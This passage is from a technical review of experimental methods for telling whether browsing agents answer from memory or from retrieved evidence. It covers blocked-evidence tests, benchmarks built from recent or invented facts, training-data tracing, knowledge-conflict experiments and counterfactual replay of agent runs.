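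The prompts could also have caused part of the fall. The closed-book prompt instructed models to commit to their best answer and guess when uncertain. The default search prompt instructed them to note uncertainty and "avoid unsupported speculation". When an agent reached its step or text limit, the software prompted it for an answer based on the information it had gathered, which does not encourage answering from memory. A model that followed both sets of instructions perfectly would have scored lower in the blocked condition.

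Most of the lost answers probably did not become honest refusals, though. Song and colleagues scored 25 models and agents on whether they declined to answer when they lacked the necessary facts and answered when they had them. The best score was 53.95% and GPT-5's was 8.89%. Those models are older than the ones in the blocked-evidence test, but the problem was widespread.

The same study suggests another explanation, that a long, cluttered search can keep a model from using facts it could otherwise recall. Song and colleagues studied questions where an agent had all the necessary facts, from pages or memory. In 17.7% of these cases, GPT-5 failed to apply a fact it could recall when asked separately. In 32.9%, it failed after a noisy search although it could answer from the relevant evidence alone. A library containing only distractors would probably make both problems worse.

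Liu, Zhu and colleagues left the evidence in place and compared different agents on the same question. Agents that retrieved a gold document usually answered correctly, and agents that missed it almost never did. Three of the six agents, GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had each answered more than a fifth of the questions without tools in the closed-book test. So these agents rarely give a remembered answer unless they also find support for it. This favours the view that they are sensitive to evidence, and makes it unlikely that they search without using what they find.

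Retrieving the gold document doesn't show whether an agent discovered the answer there or confirmed it. An agent that guesses the right name will search for that name and retrieve the gold document, in which case it found the evidence because it already knew the answer.

The comparison also casts doubt on one of the figures behind the researchers' conclusion. In *LiveBrowseComp*, GLM 5.1 seemed to use only 24.7% of the supporting evidence it retrieved, yet it answered 74.1% of the questions correctly in the tests by Liu, Zhu and colleagues. The two studies ran the model with different software, but the gap suggests that the *LiveBrowseComp* measure misses much of the evidence the agent uses. For instance, it may count a document as unused each time the agent retrieves it again.

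Agents sometimes rely on what they remember even when search fails to support it. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search engine with a model that wrote documents of controlled quality. Even when every document was factually wrong, many agents still answered HotpotQA questions from memory. These questions are based on Wikipedia and often concern general knowledge. Perhaps agents keep a firm memory and drop a tentative guess, which would be sensible, but testing this would require measuring the model's confidence before it searched.

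A more decisive experiment would take the questions a model answers correctly without tools and test how blocking the evidence affects each answer.

| What happens in the blocked run | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The agent searches for the right name, finds no support and declines to answer | It guesses and checks, and is sensitive to missing evidence |
| It searches for the right name, then adopts a wrong one from a distractor | Misleading pages override its memory |
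| It searches for the right name and answers with it anyway | Memory is enough for it to commit |
| The right name never appears | Searching, or the prompt for searching, keeps it from recalling the answer |

Rousseau and colleagues already sort final answers similarly, separating confident errors from abstentions and from runs that exhaust their budget of tool calls. Adding an instruction to guess to the blocked test would remove the difference in prompts. A separate run with a search tool that returns nothing would show how much of the drop comes from the distractors and how much from the lack of confirmation.

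### Questions that lie outside memory

Another way to separate memory from search is to ask about things the model has had no chance to learn. The same researchers built LiveBrowseComp, a benchmark of 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact from the 90 days before its construction. Filters removed anything widely reported from recent records of news events, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes, and annotators started from what remained. Other annotators then looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and the researchers discarded any question that didn't need recent information.

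All 11 models scored below 2% on these questions without tools. With search, their avg@4 scores ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT 5.4. Hardly any of these correct answers can have come from memory, so the agents could find things they didn't know.

The agents scored 14 to 36 points lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp, where they scored between 51.4% and 77.3%. To check whether the new questions were harder, the researchers gave both sets to human participants, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. The participants solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. *LiveBrowseComp* infers that the agents scored lower because memory no longer helped them. The number of turns the agents took also supports this explanation. On BrowseComp, they settled a cluster of questions within very few turns, as one would expect if they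 already suspected the answer, and this cluster largely disappeared on the new set.

The inference is plausible, but questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for agents. Recent, obscure pages may be missing from a search index or difficult for a page-reading tool to open, and every agent used the same search service. Also, if the scores had dropped only because the agents lost remembered answers, the models that remembered most should have dropped furthest. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp from memory and its score fell by 32.4 points, while GLM 5.1 answered about half as many from memory and its score fell by 34.1 points. Something else must have contributed, and background knowledge is a likely candidate because it can help an agent choose good queries and recognise a relevant page without supplying the answer.

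Memory can still help a model answer the new questions, because only one clue has to be recent and the answer itself can be old. For example, one question starts from a software vulnerability published in 2026, but its answer is 2020, the year of a flaw in another product. Later models may also learn the benchmark's facts in training, so anyone using it needs to repeat the closed-book test for each new model.

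Invented facts don't age in this way. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Mind-ParaWorld, in which agents research 1,608 fictional futures involving real athletes, companies and products. For each question, a model writes a set of "atomic facts", small pieces of information that together determine one answer. Another model simulates the search engine, which returns four results per query. One of the results contains an atomic fact if the query asks for that fact alone, but all four are noise if the query combines several requests.

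This arrangement makes attribution unusually clear, because the answer depends on values invented for the test and a log records which query revealed each one. The agents combined facts well when they had all of them, but they were weaker at collecting evidence and judging when they had enough. Neither weakness would show in a benchmark where memory could fill the gaps.

Some questions compare two products or two players, so an agent with no information could still guess right half the time, and a closed-book run is still necessary as a baseline. The simulated search engine also rewards one style of query, which may not be the best style on the real web. Tests with recent or invented facts show what an agent does when memory can't help, but the same agent may rely heavily on memory for ordinary questions.

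### Looking for the source in the training data

All these tests attribute to memory whatever the agent can still answer without its evidence. Searching the training data can add positive support for that attribution by showing where the model might have learned a fact.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) made this possible for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. OLMoTrace finds the longest passages in a model's response that also occur word for word in the 4.6 trillion tokens of training text. It keeps the passages made up of the least common words and lists up to ten matching documents for each. A sorted index of the training text lets it do this in about 4.5 seconds per response. When a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in the training documents and could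 link to the original web page.

Exact matching fails when the model rephrases what it learned. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with the variables renamed. OLMoTrace worked on very short snippets, but beyond 15 tokens it did much worse than a method designed for altered code, because each new name broke the match. Paraphrasing a claim would cause the same problem. Even an exact match shows only that the text was available in training, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the output.

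Influence functions are an attempt to measure causes. They estimate how the model's output would change if training had left out a particular example:

influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example, z′ is the output in question and L is the loss, which is lower when the model gives a text higher probability. The two gradients ∇L show how small changes to the weights affect the loss on each text. H is the curvature of the training loss, and correcting for it turns the comparison of gradients into an estimate of what retraining without z would do. Computing H exactly is impossible for a large model, so every practical method approximates it.

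The training examples that most influence a model's factual answer often don't state the fact. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, traced the factual answers of an 8-billion-parameter model through all 365 million passages of its training data. They checked the results by training the model for one more step on each passage they found. Training on passages chosen by their influence method raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for passages chosen by keyword search. But keyword search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact. Many influential passages only mentioned one of the names involved or made a common answer more likely.

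In *Under the Influence* (November 2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues reached a similar result with a more controlled test. They trained small models with and without the sentences that linked the two names in each fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, then looked at facts that only the fully trained model had learned. At most 35% of the ten training sentences ranked most influential mentioned both names. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the names.

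Removing the linking sentences lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy on facts with enough support in its training data only from 20.5% to 17.3%, even though the researchers had also removed many sentences that mentioned just one of the names. *Rewriting History* (2025) likewise found that models kept much of their knowledge after training without the documents that seemed most relevant. A model can apparently piece together or guess many facts from scattered evidence, in which case there is no single source to find.

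Attribution works better when experimenters plant the fact themselves, because real facts rarely have a clear origin. *DATE-LM* (2025) added false statements to the training data, such as a claim that an Italian cheese came from Canada. Removing the ten most influential examples for each subject and retraining made the model repeat the falsehoods less often. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) used only fictitious facts, so the documents stating them were the only possible source.

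Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models, because the developers don't release it. Even when they can, finding a claim there often doesn't show whether a browsing agent remembered it or retrieved it, because an encyclopedia article the agent opened may also have been in the training data. True, widely published claims will usually appear in both the training data and the agent's search results. A match is most useful when the agent repeats an unusual error. If that error appears in the training data but on none of the pages the agent retrieved, memory is by far the most likely source.

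## Setting the agent's memory against what its tools return

Experimenters can plant an error in only one source instead of waiting for an unusual one to turn up. They find out what a model answers from memory, have a tool return a different answer, and see which of the two the model gives. Researchers call this disagreement between memory and tool output a knowledge conflict.

### Running the experiment

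A knowledge-conflict experiment takes four steps.

1. Ask the model a question with no tools and record the answer as its memory answer, even if it is wrong.
2. Write a tool result that gives a different answer of the same kind, such as another person or another year.
3. Put this result where the tool's real output would go, and keep the rest of the prompt the same.
4. Record whether the final answer matches memory, matches the tool, mentions both or matches neither. The last group includes third answers and refusals.

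In the first step, a guess can easily be mistaken for a memory. To check for this, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, asked each model for background information along with its answer, then showed the model that text and repeated the question. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, between 2.3% and 16.6% of the answers changed, depending on the model. They dropped those questions because a model that changes its answer after reading its own supporting text probably didn't hold the answer firmly.

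The contradicting result needs checking too, since many questions have more than one right answer. *MemToC*, a benchmark of conflicts between memory and tools, rejected any false answer that Wikidata listed as another true one. Scoring can also distort the results. In a pilot for *MemToC*, a Llama model seemed to follow wrong tool results 47% of the time when the scorer first extracted the final answer. The rate was 6% when the scorer just measured word overlap between the response and each candidate, because the extra words in long responses lowered the overlap score.

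Many studies summarise the outcome as a memorization ratio:

M = m / (m + c)

Here m is the number of answers that match memory and c the number that match the contradicting result. The ratio ignores answers that match neither, so M is 25% if 10 answers match memory, 30 match the tool and 60 match neither. A low ratio is also ambiguous. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the ratio may be low because the model never knew the original answers to some questions, and so had no memory for the context to override.

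### From swapped names to written passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created conflicts between a model's memory and a passage by replacing the answer in the passage with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

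The models in these tests had just been trained further on a set of questions and passages. The memorization ratio was 29.5% on questions from that set but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared in it. Much of the models' reliance on memory therefore involved answers from their recent training. On questions from the training set, the ratio also rose with model size, from below 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

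Text with a swapped name often still contains clues to the original. Xie and colleagues cite a sentence that calls London the capital of the USA and places the Washington Monument there. Given this sentence, ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The researchers then had ChatGPT write complete passages supporting each false answer. Models that had kept their original answers despite the swapped names mostly gave the false answers when shown these passages. With two such passages in the context, the memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4.

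The ratio was much higher when some of the evidence agreed with the model. With one passage on each side, it was 43.0% for ChatGPT and 65.4% for GPT-4, and with two on each side, it was 63.3% and 75.4%. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but a ratio above 50% is not a fault in itself, because a reader who already has some reason to believe one of two equally good passages should favour it. Sensitivity to order is harder to defend. The ratio for a small Llama model was 33.3% when the passage that agreed with its memory came first and 82.8% when it came second.

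### One question in four cases

*MemToC* applies the method to tool calls and records which source is right. It starts from 3,912 sub-questions in ToolHop, a benchmark of multi-step questions with working tools. Removing duplicates, calculations and faulty items left 542 factual questions, each of which was given a plausible false answer. When the correct answer was a person, the false one was usually someone of the same occupation, gender and nationality, born within 45 years of that person.

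Each question appears in four conditions: the tool returns the right answer, a false answer, an error message or nothing. Three wordings of the instructions bring the total to 6,504 episodes. The prompt tells the model that it has already called the tool and can't call it again, so the test covers only what the model does with a result.

One question is which actor played Colonel Sherman T. Potter in M\*A\*S\*H. The right answer is Harry Morgan, and the false answer is McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer in the series. Suppose that, from memory, some models give the right answer and others give Alan Alda.

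| Memory answer | Tool result | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Morgan | Harry Morgan | Answer "Harry Morgan" |
| Harry Morgan | McLean Stevenson | Keep the memory answer |
| Alan Alda | Harry Morgan | Switch to the tool's answer |
| Alan Alda | McLean Stevenson | Decline, and point out the disagreement |

In the real test, a model that had answered "Harry Morgan" from memory switched to "McLean Stevenson" when the tool returned that name.

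A source-preference rate can mislead because always preferring the same source doesn't give the best response in every row. Suppose two models each face 100 conflicts in which memory is right and 100 in which the tool is right. The first model follows the tool in half of each group and its memory in the other half. The second follows the tool whenever the tool is right and its memory otherwise. Both have a tool-preference rate of 50%, but the first answers 100 of the 200 questions correctly and the second answers all of them correctly.

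The four instruction-tuned models in *MemToC*, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, were nothing like the second model.

| Model | Kept a correct memory (%) | Followed a correct tool (%) | Repeated the tool when both were wrong (%) | Declined after a tool error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1 | 93.1 | 78.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2 | 86.3 | 79.4 | 99.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5 | 91.8 | 86.0 | 80.6 |
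| Mistral-7B | 10.9 | 86.0 | 78.4 | 73.9 |

The smaller models tested in *MemToC* followed the tool most of the time, whether it was right or wrong. A much larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, kept a correct memory in only 21% of cases. *MemToC* did not test any proprietary models, and the models it did test are all far weaker than those behind current search agents.

Llama-3.1-8B had answered 162 of the questions correctly from memory under one wording. It gave the correct remembered answer only 9% of the time when the tool returned an error saying its service was unavailable, and 35% of the time when the error said it lacked permission. A failed call can therefore suppress an answer the model is able to give. This may help explain why the search agents in *LiveBrowseComp* scored lower with a library of irrelevant pages than with no tools.

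The percentages also depend heavily on how plausible the false answers are. During development, two annotators replaced nearly all the false answers in an early version with more believable ones. The rate at which models repeated a wrong tool's answer then rose by 15 to 22 percentage points. The 70-billion-parameter model kept 83.7% of its correct memories on an earlier version of the benchmark, but only 21.3% on the final one.

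### What training gained and cost

*MemToC* then tried to train the models to choose better between their memory and tool results. It used each question twice, once with a correct tool result and once with a false one, and the correct answer was always the target. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to write the target answer, while direct preference optimization trained them to prefer it to a specific wrong answer. A method counted as successful if the model kept more of its correct memories without becoming less likely to follow a correct tool. All tests used questions that the trained model had not seen.

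Supervised fine-tuning and preference training both succeeded on Llama and Gemma and failed on Qwen and Mistral. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of correct memories kept by 14.3 points for Llama and 17.0 points for Gemma, while preference training raised it by 5.8 and 9.3 points. After supervised fine-tuning, Gemma also followed correct tools 5.6 points more often, so it had become somewhat better at distinguishing good results from bad ones.

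Supervised fine-tuning made Mistral less likely to follow tools in general. Mistral seemed to improve most because it kept its correct memories 41.8 points more often, but it also followed correct tool results 27.6 points less often and declined to answer after a tool error 57.7 points less often. Qwen instead became more likely to repeat any tool result, including wrong ones.

Instructions had similar drawbacks. When told to trust its own knowledge if confident, Llama kept correct memories 32 points more often, but followed correct tools 9 points less often and refused after errors 54 points less often. In 19 of the study's 20 combinations of method and model, the method made the model less likely to decline after tool errors or on unanswerable questions.

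A training run or a single sentence in the prompt can change whether an agent relies more on its memory or on what its tools return. An overseer who has measured this for one version of an agent needs to measure it again after an update.

### An earlier study of tools and memory

Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, looked for conflicts that arise by themselves. They asked seven models each question twice, once with instructions to use only memory and once with instructions to use only tools. A conflict was any case in which the answers differed:

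f(q) ≠ f(q; T)

where q is the question, f the model and T its set of tools. GPT-4o contradicted itself in this way on 14.1% of questions and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 83.2%. Cheng and colleagues give 49.8% as the average across models, but the seven rates in their results average 39.9%.

Natural conflicts don't require anyone to invent a false result, but they mix several causes. The tool may be wrong, the model may have called it incorrectly, or the model may have misread what it returned. Many of the questions were mathematical, and a model that solves an equation without a calculator is computing an answer rather than recalling one. A high conflict rate in mathematics is therefore poor evidence of a clash between stored knowledge and a tool.

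The study also asked the models to choose between their two answers. It reports that the three weakest models almost never favoured the tool, with "tool bias" of 0.2% or less, whereas *MemToC* found nearly the opposite for small models. However, the bias figures do not seem to measure what their definitions describe. Cheng and colleagues define tool bias and memory bias as rates within two kinds of conflict. Yet for six of the seven models, the two figures add up exactly to the share of questions on which memory and tool *agreed*. For the seventh, the sum is within 0.2 points of that share. There is no reason to expect this of rates calculated only over conflicts, so these figures are not good evidence against the results in *MemToC*.

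### Why published rates disagree

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that many findings contradict each other because they come from different kinds of experiment. If a model sees a single document, its response depends mainly on how coherent the document is. If the model's own answer is also an option, the response depends on how well the model knows the fact. If the instructions name a source to trust, they outweigh both factors. *Task Matters* (2025) had already proposed that a model's response to a conflict depends on which knowledge the task requires.

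To test this, Jeripity Venkata gave five models 450 questions from PopQA and a one-sentence false answer to each. In one condition, the model saw only the false sentence and the question. In another, the conversation first showed the model giving its own answer, then a new source that contradicted it. In a smaller test with 100 questions, the model was told to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence.

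| Model | False sentence alone (%) | After giving its own answer (%) | Told to use its own knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

When the instructions told the models to use only the document, all five followed the document essentially every time. Two studies of the same model could therefore correctly report that it follows a false document almost always or almost never, depending on their instructions.

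The proposal is a useful warning against comparing unlike experiments, but its account of the older studies is unreliable. Jeripity Venkata contrasts a 47% rate of ignoring the document in Longpre and colleagues with a 96% rate of following it in Xie and colleagues. The main results in Longpre and colleagues include no overall rate, only ratios that vary widely with the model and the questions. The nearest match in Xie and colleagues is ChatGPT's memorization ratio of 3.7%, which came from a test with two contradicting passages. Jeripity Venkata also presents a paper credited to Augenstein as contradicting Xie and colleagues, but the identifier in that reference belongs to the paper by Xie and colleagues, which reports both findings.

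The middle condition also doesn't cleanly test memory against a document, because the model's earlier answer is in the context too. The model may stick to that answer to stay consistent rather than because it recalls the fact again. The same problem arises when an agent writes a guess in its reasoning before it searches.

#### Familiar facts

The five models generally held on to well-known facts more often than obscure ones. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false one for 94.6% of the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 71.0% of the most-viewed. The paper's safety discussion mistakenly gives the higher figure for well-known facts.

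Some of this pattern may reflect missing knowledge. Without any document, the models answered only 39.6% to 62.0% of the questions correctly, and they probably did worse on obscure subjects. A model that guessed the director of a little-known film discards little knowledge by changing its answer. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) checked for this in *Memory vs. Context?*, a study of 31 models. Some small models almost never used memory when a prompt contradicted them about a book's author, but those models could not name any of the authors without the contradiction either.

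Fouilhé and colleagues also tested whether models rely more on memory for countries that people write about often. 17 of the 31 models did, but the largest, Qwen3-32B, did not. Models trained on far more text may know even rarely mentioned countries well enough that frequency stops mattering. The frequency figures came from a general collection of text, which may not match the models' training data.

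#### Plausibility and length

Coherent writing does influence models' answers. In the same study, a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating a false claim raised the probability of the false answer in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points compared with a single sentence. But length alone can also have an effect. Inserting an unrelated text about plant cells between a false claim and the question raised one Pythia model's rate of giving the false answer from 29% to 93%. In some other model families, the same filler made the false answer less likely, by up to 38.8 points. Comparing a short edited sentence with a long written passage therefore requires a control for length.

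#### More than one source

A browsing agent usually retrieves several results, which together can override its memory. Xie and colleagues found that ChatGPT's memorization ratio was 30.0% when one in three passages agreed with its memory and 86.2% when two in three did. Jeripity Venkata argues that enough passages nearly eliminate reliance on memory, citing a ratio below 3.6% from an experiment with 50 to 100 passages. An appendix to the cited paper, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), reports that the ratio was still 2% to 15% after the researchers altered every passage.

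Irrelevant passages also make a model less likely to answer from memory. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one unrelated passage with each question and offered "uncertain" as a possible answer. It chose its memory answer in 9.8% of cases and "uncertain" in 72.0%, although it had answered every question without a passage.

#### Language and type of question

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, tested six models in ten languages on conflicts between what a model knows and what a passage says. On average, the models kept a correct answer despite a contradicting passage in 13.4% of cases for facts about named people and things, and in 28.4% for yes-or-no questions that required reasoning. The researchers attribute the difference to models resisting contradiction more strongly when the knowledge is part of a chain of reasoning, but the question format may explain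 some of it. A model that doesn't adopt the passage's answer to a yes-or-no question will almost always give its original answer, while on a question about a name it can also give a third answer.

For facts about names, the share ranged from 10.7% in Afrikaans to 16.4% in Chinese. The study also paired questions in one language with evidence in another. It concludes that evidence in a related language is more persuasive for facts about names, while evidence in a high-resource language (one with plenty of training data) is more persuasive for reasoning. This explanation needs a better test, because the paper treats Bengali as high-resource in one passage and lower-resource in another.

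#### Wording and presentation

Fouilhé and colleagues found that the form of the question alone could change a model's use of memory by up to 95 points, although their abstract gives 80. The largest change came from replacing a question-and-answer format with a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of". In *MemToC*, the share of correct memories that each model kept varied by 7 to 15 points depending on how the instructions were worded. This moved Qwen from first to last among the four instruction-tuned models.

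How evidence is labeled also affects how often some models repeat it. When *MemToC* presented the same false value as a snippet from a document search instead of as tool output, Qwen repeated it 35 points less often and Llama 11 points less often. The other three models, including an untuned version of Llama, showed no clear change. Question-answering experiments with pasted passages may therefore understate how readily some agents accept the output of tools they call.

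### When memory and the page agree

Suppose a model adopts the tool's answer in 90% of conflicts between the tool and its memory. If the tool then returns an answer the model already knew, and the model gives that answer, the 90% rate doesn't imply that the answer probably came from the tool.

One model might copy whatever the tool returns, while another recalls an answer first and changes it only if the tool's answer differs. Both would give the same answers in all four cases of the M\*A\*S\*H question. Yet when memory and the tool both supply "Harry Morgan", the first model takes the name from the tool and the second takes it from memory. We could not tell the models apart by their answers, however many conflicts we tested. As in the earlier worked example with the contradicting page, a switch to "McLean Stevenson" shows that the agent would give up a correct answer, not that it needed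 the tool to reach the correct one.

In one experiment, Longpre and colleagues came close to testing agreement directly. They replaced the answer in a passage with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", so the passage still agreed with what the model had learned but in different words. The models gave the original name more often than when the passage named someone else, so their behaviour under contradiction was a poor guide to their behaviour under agreement. This doesn't prove that the original names came from memory, because a model could have read "Simon Peter" and converted it to the more familiar form. The models had also had extra training on questions of this kind, which may have taught them which form to prefer.

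The same experiment shows that an edit can disrupt a model's answers even when it contradicts nothing. In at least 15% of cases, the models gave neither of the two names, although they had answered correctly with the original passage. Strict scoring accounts for part of this, since 16 of the 40 such answers the researchers examined were forms of the original answer. Others were unrelated phrases from the passage or were made up.

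A model is more likely to reject a tool's result when the result is strange. Some of the false answers in Jeripity Venkata's tests were impossible, such as one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Llama rejected some of these answers. That is little evidence about whether it would ignore a typical page with an ordinary mistake, and counting such cases makes a model seem to rely on its memory more than it does.

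An experimenter can estimate this disturbance by adding a control in which the tool returns the right answer under another name. Any change in behaviour in this control comes from the edit, not from a contradiction. It also helps to use believable false answers, several wordings, and only questions that the model answers consistently without tools.

Most of these experiments don't let the model search again after a surprising result, as a browsing agent naturally would. *MemToC* forbids a second call, and the other studies give the model fixed text. An agent that could keep searching might read "McLean Stevenson", open two more pages and return to "Harry Morgan". Its final answer would match its memory, but the false result would have caused both extra page visits.

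## Changing the retrieved content and running the agent again

Knowledge-conflict experiments show how a model tends to treat contradictory text, but not how a page affected a particular run. To find that out, an experimenter can use counterfactual replay, which means returning to a saved point in the run, changing one piece of retrieved content and letting the same agent continue. Unlike a model answering from fixed text, the replayed agent can still search again or open other pages.

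### Replaying from a saved state

A replay takes four steps.

1. Save the agent's state just before it receives the page, including everything in its context and the state of its tools.
2. Prepare two versions of what comes next, one with the original page and one with the page deleted, masked or replaced.
3. Run the agent several times from each version, with the same model and settings.
4. Count how often the action occurs in each set of runs, and report the difference with its margin of error.

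The difference estimates reliance as defined earlier, P(a | x, r) − P(a | x, r′). The original page needs new runs too, even though one run with it already exists, because an agent restarted from the same point may act differently even if nothing has changed. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a protocol for diagnosing agent failures, changes one of the agent's actions and runs the agent from there five times. It calls the next five runs, which keep the original action, a placebo. Before either set of runs, it repeats the earlier steps and checks that every tool result matches the record byte for byte.

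Mukhopadhyay and colleagues applied the method to search results. They deleted one of the ten documents shown at one step, kept everything before that step as logged, and ran the agent again from that point. They repeated this for every document at every search step, so a run with 20 searches and five replays per deletion would need 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000 replays.

Restoring the tools can be harder than restoring the text. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun et al., 2026) used a local search service that always returned the same results for the same query. On the live web, pages change and search engines reorder their results. An experimenter can serve saved copies of the pages from the original run, but in the altered run, the agent may ask for a page that nobody saved. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be repeated safely. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026)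 used simulated tools and excluded real tools with side effects.

*CausalFlow* (2026) avoids the problem for browsing tasks by having a language model predict how the altered run would have ended. This uses fewer resources than rerunning the agent, but the prediction may be wrong. On a 2025 benchmark that Shah cites, the best automated judge identified the step responsible for a failure only about 14% of the time. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that anyone who explains an agent's behaviour by its history should test the explanation by running the same agent from the same restored state, changing only the aspect of the history used in the explanation.

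### What to put in the page's place

| Change | What it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the page | Whether the agent needed it | The context gets shorter, and another source may supply the same fact |
| Substitute an irrelevant page of the same length and format | Whether the agent needed the page's content | An irrelevant result may itself prompt a new search |
| Change one value on the page | Whether the agent follows what the page says | The agent may reject a strange value or find the original elsewhere |
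| Reword the page without changing its meaning | How much editing alone disturbs the agent | The rewording may drop a detail the agent used |

Replacement text should match the original in length and format because changes to either can alter answers by themselves, as Fouilhé and colleagues found when they inserted unrelated text about plant cells. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, avoids deleting steps on the grounds that deletion puts the system in a situation it would not normally meet. This is a good reason not to delete a tool's response while leaving the call in place, but it matters less for a single search result, since the search engine could easily have returned a different list.

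A larger edit also makes a model seem to rely more on its memory. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) replaced dates in retrieved passages with false ones and asked the question again. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters kept the original date in 4.6% of cases when the false date was 2 to 5 years away, in 8.2% when it was 18 to 40 years away, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away.

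The experimenter also has to change every copy of the fact. Abbas and colleagues at first edited the text of each passage but not its title, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029. A model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title. When they corrected this and dropped cases where the question contained the answer, the measured share of answers from memory fell by roughly half.

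An agent's context holds even more copies, in search snippets, summaries and the agent's own notes. If the agent wrote down Linda Lingle's name at step 3, deleting the source page at step 9 leaves the name in the context. Starting the replay before the agent first read the page solves this, because the agent then writes new notes.

### Thirty-three claims replayed

*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) reports an unusually well-matched replay. A model received a table of five candidates and had to determine whether exactly one qualified. One value that could change the answer was marked as not supplied. The instructions defined this as unknown, not false, and allowed one tool call to look the value up.

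Qwen3-32B gave 512 first responses to 256 such prompts. In 33 of those responses, it named a candidate without looking up the missing value. Bronder restored the exact text of each of these conversations and continued it three times with the same random seed, adding a different tool response each time. The three tool responses had the same format and length and differed only in one character, a code whose meaning the prompt had explained.

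| Tool response | Result in the 33 cases |
|---|---|
| The value rules out the model's answer | It withdrew the answer in all 33 |
| The value supports the model's answer | It kept the answer in all 33 |
| The lookup returns no value | It kept the answer in all 33 |

The content of the response must have caused the withdrawals, since an extra turn with an empty response changed nothing. Bronder also rotated the meanings of the codes between prompts, so the model can't have learned to back down whenever it saw a particular letter.

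In these results, the measured effect of the supporting response also depended on what replaced it. The model gave the same answer after the supporting response and the empty response, so that comparison showed no effect. Replacing the supporting response with one that ruled the answer out showed the largest possible effect. An experimenter who tried only the empty response would have concluded that the model ignored the tool.

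Withdrawal occurred in all 33 cases, but with so few cases, the true rate in this setup could be as low as 91%. The tasks were artificial, and the experimenter supplied the tool response rather than waiting for the model to request it. The unsupported claims also depended partly on chance, since 29 of the 31 prompts that produced one did so under only one of two random seeds. A Gemma model called the tool in all 512 of its responses, so there were no unsupported claims to replay.

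### Random variation between runs

A model set to temperature zero always chooses the most probable token, but its runs can still differ. Mahale cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 such completions of one prompt produced 80 different texts. They matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged, because a server's calculations vary slightly with the number of requests it processes together. Mahale recommends measuring how much replays differ when nothing has been changed, and not reporting any effect smaller than that difference.

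The number of runs limits what a replay can detect. With five runs in each condition, the smallest nonzero difference in observed rates is 20 percentage points. Distinguishing a 95% chance of an action from a 35% chance takes about a dozen runs per condition. Distinguishing 95% from 94% takes about 8,000 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

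Using the same random seeds in both conditions can reduce the noise. *TRACER* (2026), a method for deciding how much of each tool's output an agent should keep, compares three pairs of runs with matching seeds. Matching seeds help less once the contexts differ. The sampler divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, one for each possible token and sized in proportion to its probability, then picks the token whose interval contains a randomly drawn number. Changing the page moves the boundaries between intervals, so the same number may select a different token.

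Mahale simulated this with pairs of probability distributions that overlapped by 82%. With shared random numbers, the two draws produced the same token between 0.4% and 63% of the time, depending on the size of the vocabulary and how concentrated the probabilities were. A sampler that uses both distributions can reach the full 82%, but it needs the model's probabilities from both runs.

### Later steps

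To explain why the agent made a particular search, the experimenter can stop the replay once the agent has chosen its next action. If the aim is to explain the final answer, the experimenter has to decide what happens between the changed content and that answer.

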